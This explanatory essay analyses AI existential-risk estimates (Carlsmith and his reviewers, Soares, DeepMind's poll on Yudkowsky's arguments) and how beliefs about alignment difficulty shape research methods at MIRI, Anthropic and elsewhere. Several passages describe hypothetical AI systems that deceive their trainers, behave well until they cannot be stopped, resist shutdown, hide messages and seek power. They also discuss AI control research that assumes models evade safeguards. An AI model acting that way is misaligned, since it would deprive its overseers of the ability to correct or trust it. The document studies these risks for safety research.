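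1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
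5. **Disempowerment:** the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith warned that his central estimate was unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

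Even the premise called "alignment difficulty" is only partly about how hard alignment is. It compares two kinds of system, so it can be true because alignment is hard or because developers are easily tempted by flawed systems. Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build, but he gave the premise only a 40% probability, partly because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it encounters, and partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment.

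### The reviewers' numbers

The table shows the answers of Carlsmith and six reviewers, and the median answers of 21 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) who answered the same questions in 2023. All figures are percentages. The "product" column multiplies the six answers, and the last column is the overall probability each person stated.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
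|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
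| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

The reviewers are a poor sample of the research schools. Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agent-foundations agenda and ran the institute in 2021, is the only one in the table who clearly represented a school. Nanda ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, but in late 2021 he was only just starting as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. We therefore can't use his numbers to judge how years of such work affect a person's beliefs. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and strategy, and Garfinkel on AI governance. Several of the reviewers left out of the table were academic philosophers.

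Comparing Nanda and Soares is still useful, because both thought the alignment-difficulty premise likely but reached very different totals. Soares put 95% on a similar premise in his main estimate, which appears in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If Nanda had answered 95% instead of 70% and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only from 9% to 12%.

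That calculation is slightly unfair to Soares because he used a shorter version of the argument that leaves out incentives. His 95% corresponds to two of Nanda's estimates, 50% for incentives and 70% for alignment difficulty. Replacing those two with the single 95% raises Nanda's total to 24%, still less than a third of Soares's 77%.

Soares also made quick guesses for all six premises, shown in the table, and their product is 7.7 times Nanda's. Incentives account for a factor of 2, because Nanda gave even odds that people would have strong reasons to build systems of this kind. High-impact failures and disempowerment each account for a factor of about 1.5, while timelines and alignment difficulty each account for only about 1.3.

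Kokotajlo's answer on alignment difficulty was only five points above Nanda's, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. Aschenbrenner gave alignment difficulty the same 40% as Carlsmith, but his estimate of the overall risk was a tenth of Carlsmith's. The anonymous engineer gave alignment difficulty 80% but put the overall risk at 2%, because he or she expected early warnings and feedback to prevent very damaging failures. The superforecasters also gave alignment difficulty a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but their estimate of the overall risk was far lower than his, mainly because they doubted that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity.

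Garfinkel is the main exception. His overall estimate is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, and alignment difficulty accounts for more of the gap than any other premise. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called this premise the most important point of disagreement.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith differed over how goals learned in training carry over to new situations. Garfinkel imagined a planning system whose trainers penalise anything close to violence and also penalise walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door. In a new building the system sometimes uses other fire exits, but it still refrains from violence. Its goals are flawed, but not in a way that leads it to seek power. Garfinkel thought that if trainers consistently penalised coercion, only an extremely large failure of generalisation could produce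 a system that tried to conquer the world. He added that some failures are unnatural for a technology. For example, no sensible way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. He left open whether a useful AI that kills everyone would be an unnatural failure of this kind or a more natural one, like a plane crash.

Carlsmith replied that he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives. In his example, developers might train a system to do science, and it might develop the goal of gaining scientific knowledge whatever harm that caused. If it understood that developers would correct it for misbehaving, it would behave well until nobody could stop it, and training would keep reinforcing the wrong goal. Carlsmith accepted that this was a fairly specific story. Garfinkel said he was confused about how much the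 ability to plan increases the risk.

### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

Soares objected to the whole method because people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, whatever the argument is about. That pushes the answer towards 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares also thought people should grow more confident as they go down the list. If the first few steps of a detailed forecast come true, the forecaster probably understood something important, and the remaining steps deserve higher probabilities than they seemed to at first.

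His own answers showed the effect: they came to 77% when the argument had three premises and 69% when it had six. Kokotajlo shared the worry, which may be why he gave an overall estimate of 65% even though his answers to the six premises multiply to 44%.

Soares pointed out that survival can be broken into steps as well. Suppose it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. His illustrative probabilities for these, 50%, 75% and 60%, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith doubted that survival required all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

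Carlsmith's broader reply was that some arguments need several things to be true. Any catastrophe of this kind requires that someone builds the AI, that aligning it is not trivial, and that people fail to align it. He had also estimated a three-premise version, with 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for the remaining steps combined. This again gives about 5%. The agreement between versions is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep them consistent.

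In the shorter version, replacing Carlsmith's 35% for alignment difficulty with Soares's 95% raises Carlsmith's total to 12%. Replacing his 20% for the remaining steps with Soares's 95% instead raises it to 22%. So even with only three steps, their different beliefs about what happens after someone deploys a misaligned system affect the total more than their different beliefs about alignment difficulty.

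Soares may still be right that one underlying belief affects several answers. Twelve people, including Carlsmith, gave estimates for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Those with higher estimates for alignment difficulty also tended to have higher combined estimates for the other two, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. In so small a group, that could be due to chance. A real correlation would need explaining, because how hard alignment is and how well society responds to accidents seem to be separate facts. Carlsmith suggested that the most likely link between them was a general judgement, such as whether "Eliezer is right about stuff". Trust in Yudkowsky's outlook could also influence both researchers' beliefs about difficulty and their choice of methods.

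### How the estimates have aged

Most of these numbers date from 2021, and Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10% by May 2022. Nanda's later estimate, reported in 2026, was at least a 10% chance of extinction. He had answered a different question in his review, so the later estimate does not show that he changed his mind. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of the effort to keep successive generations of AI safe, "I don't think it's completely doomed". Most public estimates are now single totals, such as the 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher figures in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Single totals cannot show whether the disagreement has moved from one premise to another.

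The timelines and incentives premises look much more likely than they did in 2021, now that companies widely build and sell AI agents. Treating both as certain and keeping everyone's other answers gives about 2% for Garfinkel, 10% for Carlsmith, 28% for Nanda, 63% for Kokotajlo and 81% for Soares. Nobody has endorsed these figures, and the reviewers might have changed their other answers too if they had known that such systems would arrive early. Soares, for example, thought the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

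The exercise narrows the disagreement. Soares's total is now 2.9 times Nanda's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 1.3 to that ratio, and high-impact failures and disempowerment together contribute a factor of 2.2.

### What Soares's pessimism rests on

In a 2022 essay, Soares called it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, and said this was one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views. He described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and doubted that it was very different in kind from problems humanity had solved before. He had made a similar point in his review of Carlsmith, where he argued that the problem only had to be too hard to solve in the time between someone first building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one.

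In the essay, he gave two main reasons for his pessimism. The first was that almost nobody was working on the parts of the problem he considered central, and he didn't expect most people to see the need until it was too late. The second was his prediction about those parts, that an AI system's capabilities would generalise further than its alignment.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness but didn't start to pursue it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Soares expects something similar of AI. He thinks capable systems tend to converge on good reasoning because they can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done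 from many different training tasks, but that nothing comparable pulls them towards the goals their developers intended.

He illustrated this with a fictional company that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, allow themselves to be shut down and answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to reason well about things far outside its training, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its skills carry over, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because a shutdown would interfere with almost anything it might want.

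Some people answer that a less capable AI would already be in use by then, so no single system could take control of the future. Soares replied that humans outstripped other animals abruptly, even though evolution was continuous. His opponents doubt how much this comparison shows, since developers, unlike evolution, have foresight. Carlsmith made a version of this point, saying that evolution is weak evidence about what happens when designers intelligently try to avoid the problem.

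The two also disagreed about how much warning people would get and what they would do with it. Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so a large but survivable disaster was unlikely. Even if one happened, he expected society to waste the warning, as he thought it was doing with the coronavirus pandemic. Governments had not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous, although only a few academics had an interest in continuing it, and he expected businesses to defend AI far more strongly.

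Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, he could imagine research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but doubted it would occur. Carlsmith also expected years of work with systems advanced enough to provide relevant data, so experiments would become more useful over time.

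Soares's denial depends partly on what counts as technical difficulty. He doubts that developers will be able to learn from their failures as steam engineers did, which makes an otherwise normal scientific problem much harder to solve in practice. He would probably still place alignment above the steam-engine level on Olah's scale, but if asked only whether the science was unusually hard, he might give a moderate answer. The high estimates that MIRI staff gave in Bensinger's survey may therefore overstate how hard they thought the science was.

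### What a prosaic team made of Yudkowsky's arguments

DeepMind's alignment team, which takes a prosaic approach, provides better evidence about the schools. In 2022, eight of its members rated how much they agreed or disagreed with each of the 43 numbered arguments in *AGI Ruin*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) groups 29 of the arguments by how the team responded.

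| Response | Arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Training a system on an exact goal does not make it pursue that goal. Accepting correction is unnatural for a system that reasons only about consequences. |
| Most controversial | 16 | Fast gains in capability may break many safety properties at once. Capabilities generalise further than alignment. The world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. |
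| Most disagreement | 4 | Safety requires a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. A world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now. |

The team accepted much of the argument that powerful AI could be dangerous, including some quite pessimistic-sounding claims about training. They were divided on other claims, including the central prediction of Soares's essay, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Both people who commented on that prediction leaned towards agreement, so the colleagues who resisted it left no explanation. One person who mostly agreed was hopeful because people manage to apply their values in new situations, which suggests that an AI might too.

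Team members often accepted a statement but rejected the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. They largely agreed that some problems would naturally appear first in dangerous situations, but two commented that researchers could create similar problems earlier or study them usefully in safe settings. Five people commented on Yudkowsky's claim that a weak AI could not be enough to make the world safe. Two agreed and three disagreed, one of them because such an AI could help people cooperate.

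Three people agreed or mostly agreed that nobody has a general way to give a network particular inner properties, or to check that it has them. Two mostly disagreed, arguing that interpretability could provide one.

The poll covered only part of one team, and its ratings mixed agreement with importance, since people who accepted a claim but thought it unimportant often chose a middle answer. Some respondents also rated Yudkowsky's original wording while others rated short summaries. The organiser later wished that people had rated each argument's truth and its implications for risk separately, and knew of no other group that had repeated the exercise.

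In the same later comment, the organiser thought the team's views had probably stayed much the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. The language models of the time seemed surprisingly little inclined to pursue outcomes, given how capable they were. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, took a similar position in an interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. According to Wiblin, Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but thinks this is plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

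If a few MIRI leaders and eight DeepMind researchers can represent their schools, both schools believe that a powerful misaligned system could take over and that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a system will have the intended goals. MIRI's leaders are more confident that capabilities will jump, that good behaviour will fail to carry over when they do, and that people will have little chance to correct mistakes. They also expect governments and companies to respond badly to warnings. The DeepMind researchers were more hopeful about cooperation and divided on several of these points, so the disagreement is partly within the prosaic school.

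Most of these disputed beliefs bear on whether experiments with today's systems can reveal much about later, more dangerous ones, so they are more closely tied to the choice of method than a general estimate of difficulty is. They are also the beliefs that daily work with models or theorems seems most likely to influence.

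## How beliefs about difficulty lead to methods: agendas and stated reasons

If researchers choose methods to suit how hard they think alignment is, theorists should mostly be preparing for hard versions of the problem and experimenters for easier ones. The most systematic evidence on this comes from Arb Research, a research consultancy that publishes a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety work. For the 2025 edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, its reviewers listed 74 agendas and estimated how hard a version of the problem 62 of them target.

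### What researchers are preparing for

The reviewers used three levels of difficulty. In the average case, which they also call optimistic, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, training on human text gives it roughly human values, and it cannot deceive people well without practice. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their trainers on the first attempt, hide messages in innocent-looking text and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case covers everything in between.

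The table counts the agendas at each level. The last column is for agendas that the reviewers left blank or described as mixed.

| Kind of work | Worst case | Pessimistic case | Average case | Blank or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, including agent foundations | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model internals, mostly interpretability | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model behaviour | 1 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
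| New designs meant to be safe from the start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Using AI to align AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interactions among many AIs and people | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 25 | 12 |

As expected, theory agendas target the worst case more often than agendas on model behaviour do. Six of the nine theory agendas target the worst case and none targets the average case. Of the 23 coded agendas on model behaviour, which include most of prosaic alignment, one targets the worst case and 16 target the average case.

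Interpretability agendas range from the average case to the worst case. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks completely are preparing for the worst case, because they want to predict what a model will do in untested situations. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can recognise, targets the average case, and it had more papers than any other agenda on model internals. Evaluations vary almost as much, from tests of whether a model can hide messages in its output (worst case) to tests of how long a task it can complete (average case). Studying real networks therefore doesn't require believing that alignment is easy.

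Counting agendas gives a small project the same weight as a large one. When agendas are weighted by the number of papers listed under them, worst-case agendas make up 69% of theory, 35% of work on model internals and 10% of work on model behaviour. These shares are rough because some papers appear under several agendas, but the order of the three groups stays the same. Very few people work on theory. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people in companies' training teams adjust models' behaviour, while no theory agenda with a staffing estimate has more than ten people.

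The reviewers also guessed which of 13 classic alignment problems each agenda would help with. They listed 29 agendas, from every part of the field, that address the risk that goals learned in training carry over badly to new situations (*Orthodox Problems*, 2025). Only six address the claim that accepting correction is unnatural for a capable agent, of which four are theory and two concern interactions among many AIs and people. None of the six studies the behaviour or internals of present models, even though the DeepMind researchers who rated Yudkowsky's arguments largely accepted a version of the claim. Prosaic researchers can evidently agree that a problem exists without organising their work around it.

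### How far to trust the codes

The codes are quick guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts on their own areas.

That process does not catch every error. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers coded Alex Altair's agent-foundations project as worst-case. Altair told them this was definitely wrong and "pessimistic" was closer, and they corrected the entry. In the 2025 edition, they listed him under a broader agent-foundations entry, which they coded as worst-case.

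The scale's origin is a bigger problem. Arb Research took it from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), where it is one axis of a grid of research types. Ngo gave agent foundations as an example of worst-case research, so anyone who applies his grid will tend to find that agent foundations targets the worst case. Arb Research also changed what the labels mean by using them for levels of difficulty. In Ngo's grid, average-case research improves a model's typical performance, and worst-case research tries to prevent its rarest and most harmful behaviour. Someone could look for rare failures while thinking them fairly easy to fix.

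Ngo's own placements provide a check on the reviewers' judgement. Ngo and the reviewers both put agent foundations and AI control (safeguards against models that may be working against their developers) in the worst case. But Ngo put RLHF and mechanistic interpretability in the pessimistic case, while the reviewers put training like RLHF in the average case and reverse engineering in the worst case.

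The disagreement over RLHF matters because six of the 16 average-case agendas on model behaviour are branches of what the reviewers call iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model based on its output. The reviewers seem to have made a single judgement about all six. The review's *Inference-time: Steering* page (2025), for example, repeats the assumptions listed for iterative alignment as a whole. Counting the six as one would leave 11 average-case agendas. Moving all six to the pessimistic case, where Ngo places RLHF, would change the row from 1 worst-case, 6 pessimistic and 16 average-case agendas to 1, 12 and 10. Work on model behaviour would then no longer look mainly optimistic, though it would still include only one worst-case agenda.

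### Preparing for the worst without expecting it

Even perfectly accurate codes would describe targeted difficulty, not belief. The two can differ widely, as they do at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. ARC's theorists propose a way of training or checking a model, then look for any plausible story in which the proposal fails. If they find one, they revise or drop the proposal, even if the story is unlikely to come true. Similarly, computer scientists prove that an algorithm works on every possible input, including inputs nobody expects. The method also lets ARC reject a proposal on paper, without waiting for a model dangerous enough to test it on.

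ARC's work on heuristic explanations, which Arb Research codes as worst-case, is an example. Suppose a model behaves disastrously on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input. ARC instead wants to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from the network's structure, with predictions that are provably at least as accurate as those from random sampling. A theorist can want this kind of guarantee while thinking that most models will turn out fine. Christiano had argued in 2016 that nobody had good grounds for confidence that aligning prosaic AI was infeasible, so his reason for adopting a worst-case method was not certainty that the worst case would happen.

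AI control is an experimental counterpart, and the only worst-case agenda that studies model behaviour. Researchers assume that an early powerful AI is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, then test whether they can still get useful work out of it without letting it do damage. They can assume this for a test without believing that it describes the first powerful AI.

An agenda's target is still some evidence about its authors' beliefs, because someone certain that the worst case would never happen would have little reason to prepare for it. But a researcher who gives the worst case a 10% chance could design the same project as one who gives it a 90% chance.

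### When a belief should change the method

A simple decision rule shows how large a difference in belief it takes to justify a different method. Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as she can. For each method, she multiplies her credence in each level of difficulty by the reduction in risk she would expect to achieve at that level, and adds up the results. In symbols, the value of method m is

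V(m) = Σ p(d) × v(m, d),

where the sum runs over the levels of difficulty d, p(d) is her credence in a level, and v(m, d) is what her work would achieve there. She should pick the method with the largest total.

The values below are invented and in arbitrary units. In an easy world, companies would probably succeed without her. In a medium world, experiments help a lot, and in a hard world they mostly fail to address the real problem.

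| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Theory | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An optimist gives the three levels 50%, 35% and 15%. Her totals are:

- experiment: 0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 2.7
- theory: 0.50 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.8

A pessimist gives them 5%, 25% and 70%, and theory comes out ahead:

- experiment: 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 1.9
- theory: 0.05 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.70 × 3 = 2.35

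So a belief about difficulty can be a good reason for choosing a method. Judging by the same numbers, though, the link should be loose. If we move from the optimist's credences to the pessimist's, experiment remains the better choice until the probability of the hard world reaches about 59%. People who put that probability at 15% and 55% should therefore do the same kind of work, while someone who puts it at 65% should do a different kind.

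The choice also depends on skill. An optimist who is four times as good at theory as assumed in the table should do theory, because its total rises to 3.2. The pessimist's choice is easier to reverse, since she should switch to experiments if she is just 25% better at them than assumed. The optimist should also choose theory if experiments are so crowded that one more researcher would achieve only a quarter as much, because her total for experiments then falls to about 0.7.

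The values in the table are also beliefs, and people may disagree about them more than about the credences. Ngo observes that the harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to consider most existing research useless or actively harmful. If the pessimist thinks reassuring experiments would encourage companies to build dangerous systems, and so values experiments at −1 in the hard world, the total for experiments falls from 1.9 to 0.85, well below the total for theory.

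### MIRI's reasons for choosing theory

Organisations have said publicly which of these considerations they used. MIRI had been concerned with alignment for about a decade before it made mathematics its main work in 2013. For about six of those years, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. MIRI's worry about AI therefore did not come from years of proving theorems, though that work may have deepened it.

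MIRI's reasons for moving to technical research in 2013 had at least as much to do with crowding and opportunity as with difficulty. MIRI (2013) doubted that more public outreach would achieve much, and noted that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had begun doing more of it. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant from MIRI said his reasons for the move differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He thought nobody else would start making technical progress, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, was pleased that mathematics won academic attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its draft appearing.

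In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. The last criterion depends on a belief about danger, since an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to work on making itself correctable. But the first criterion favours whatever mathematicians can do today, even if it is not the hardest part of the problem.

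In a 2015 essay, MIRI argued more directly from difficulty to theory. It asked which problems people would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Its main example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the computer's goal were instead to maximise a score that arrived from outside, programmers would know in principle what to do. The computer could:

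1. treat every program up to some length as a possible model of its surroundings;
2. discard the programs that contradict what it has observed;
3. use the remaining programs to predict the score that each plan would earn, giving more weight to simpler programs; and
4. carry out the plan with the highest predicted score.

The computer only needs each program's prediction of the score, so it never has to look inside the programs. But no such score exists for diamonds. To count them, the computer would have to look inside each program and find whatever represents carbon atoms. It would also have to keep track of those atoms after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to program this even with almost unlimited computing power, so MIRI concluded that some essential theory was missing.

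The essay also gave a reason for not relying on trial and error. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a search modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a radio that amplified signals from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation would have missed the problem unless the programmers had thought to include radio waves. MIRI expected smarter-than-human systems to find much stranger solutions. Before anyone switched such a system on, MIRI wanted to understand why its search should produce only acceptable ones.

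This is a clear case of someone giving difficulty as a reason for a method. If trial and error cannot work, alignment is harder than the steam-engine level on Olah's scale, and experiments lose much of their value. However, the argument also depends on theory arriving in time, and one of MIRI's favourite precedents is discouraging about that. By the essay's count, 46 years passed between Shannon's paper on chess and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion.

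### What MIRI did when its research failed

MIRI changed methods again in 2017, when it made a set of engineering-heavy projects its main focus. Soares said the work he found most exciting was an attempt to build practical foundations for AI without relying on the training methods behind modern neural networks. MIRI remained pessimistic about existing approaches, so its pessimism was compatible with engineering as well as with proving theorems.

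MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's verdict that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because the staff carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought it was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's research leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals and did not expect their next projects to resemble popular ones.

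The failure was in other research, and MIRI still supported agent foundations on a smaller scale, including Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of the different ways to divide a situation into an agent and its environment. Although MIRI was the institute most closely associated with pessimism, it also employed Evan Hubinger, whose biggest project that year compared 11 proposals, mostly prosaic, for building safe advanced AI.

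Under the decision rule, such a failure should mainly lower the value a pessimist assigns to the approach that failed. Suppose the pessimist in the example cuts the value of theory in the hard world from 3 to 1. Theory's total then falls to 0.95, and experiment, at 1.9, becomes the better choice. MIRI did not draw that conclusion, because it also had little hope for the experiments that others were running.

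The failure should have raised MIRI's estimate of difficulty only slightly. If a project had a 95% chance of failing in a hard world and an 80% chance in an easier one, someone who gave the hard world 70% beforehand should move to about 73% after it failed. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update similarly objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. If those concepts were wrong, these researchers' failures would all have the same cause and would be weak evidence that the problem was nearly impossible.

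In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* says this was because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which made it seem more likely that companies could build a dangerous AGI with few new ideas. Policymakers and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. For example, Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week.

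Adding policy to the decision rule as a third method can represent this change. If policy work is worth 0, 2 and 3 in the three worlds, the pessimist's total for it is 2.6, which is higher than 1.9 for experiment and the reduced 0.95 for theory. A new estimate of what policy can achieve is enough to change her choice of method, even if her beliefs about difficulty stay the same.

Someone replying to readers on MIRI's behalf said they would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. This is more informative than just citing pessimism as a reason, because it also indicates what the person would do if the belief changed.

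In a note to the update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more empirical researchers. She expected influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than seeking substantial regulation within the next one to three years. She disagreed about where MIRI's skills would be most useful, but did not dispute its view of how hard alignment is.

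Soares and Yudkowsky were so pessimistic that they thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds. Extreme pessimism can therefore lead people away from theory. Theory is likely to appeal most to people who are pessimistic enough to distrust experiments but hopeful enough to think a theory could succeed in time. A survey of working theorists could therefore miss some of the most pessimistic people in the field.

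### Anthropic's range of scenarios

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, which sets out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. According to a summary, Anthropic is most optimistic about an experimental approach but wants its projects to cover problems from easy to extremely difficult. The projects it was most excited about included better ways to supervise capable models, mechanistic interpretability, and training that rewards a model for how it does a task as well as for the result.

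Anthropic gave two main reasons for doing safety research on very large models. Some serious problems may appear only when systems approach human ability, and some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. If alignment turned out to be impossible or nearly impossible, the company saw its role as collecting evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe and warning the world.

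This plan gives experiments a use in hard worlds that the example left out. Suppose warnings based on experiments would persuade governments to stop, so that experiments are worth 3 in the hard world instead of 0.5. The pessimist's total for experiment then rises from 1.9 to 3.65, above the 2.35 for theory. Someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard should therefore still run experiments if she expects people to act on the results. This makes the choice of technical method depend partly on a political question, which Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about when they discussed how society would respond to an AI disaster.

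Anthropic said only that many scenarios are plausible and did not publish probabilities for them, so nobody can check whether its choices follow from its credences. Its research fits a wide range of beliefs. If the three worlds in the example get equal credence, experiment scores 2.5 and theory about 1.3, so a company that was completely unsure could reasonably choose experiments.

### Did the reasons come before the choice?

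*Core views on AI safety* appeared about two years after Anthropic was founded. Anthropic explained that it had concentrated on publishing research, under the motto "show, don't tell", and was now setting out its strategy because more people had become aware of progress in AI. The published reasons therefore came after much of the work they explain. They could still be true, and some of the thinking is clearly older, since Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found the company, co-wrote the 2016 paper on practical safety problems.

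But the document is weak evidence that the belief came first. A company that trains and sells large models would be about as likely to write that safety research requires large models if its founders had started with that belief as if they had adopted it because it suited their business.

MIRI's announcements are better evidence because they describe changes that were hard to make. In 2020 the institute expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, and its leaders told donors that the research they had been most excited about had not worked. They lost hope in the project and then stopped making it their main work. If people mainly come to believe whatever makes their own work seem worthwhile, MIRI's leaders should have found reasons to continue. This suggests that beliefs about a method's prospects can determine whether people continue with it, at least at MIRI.

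MIRI's experience with its methods also influenced its beliefs. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* cites the lack of technical progress, including MIRI's own, as part of the reason for thinking the situation dire. That pessimism then helped push the institute towards policy. Similarly, MIRI tried public communication on a modest scale before its leaders had much confidence in it. The response was better than expected, and they grew more hopeful and made communication a priority.

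An organisation's reasons may also differ from those of its researchers. Arb Research's catalogue quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he can very rarely get anybody to work on anything, because researchers work on what they are going to work on. It also quotes Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, on why collaborators in AI safety drift apart. In his decade of experience, two people would start with a sense of a common project and eventually reach "some deep disagreement in matters of taste". Demski did not mention how hard they thought alignment was. A difference in taste could lead two researchers to different methods and also to different judgements of difficulty, without either causing the other.

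## How the schools read the same results

A researcher's method can also shape their beliefs by affecting how much a result counts as evidence. Suppose two researchers each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Both then learn that a team caught a model misbehaving and changed its training, and that the misbehaviour went away.

One of them runs experiments. She thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, her credence in "hard" should fall to

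0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

The other works on theory. He agrees about the 90%, but thinks the fix had an 85% chance of working even in a hard world, because he expects the hard problems to appear only in much more capable systems. His credence should fall to

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.49.

Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic, and more results of the same kind would drive them further apart. After ten successes, if each were independent evidence, she would be almost certain that alignment is easy, while he would still give 36% to its being hard. (Ten fixes to similar models are far from independent, so she ought to move less than that.)

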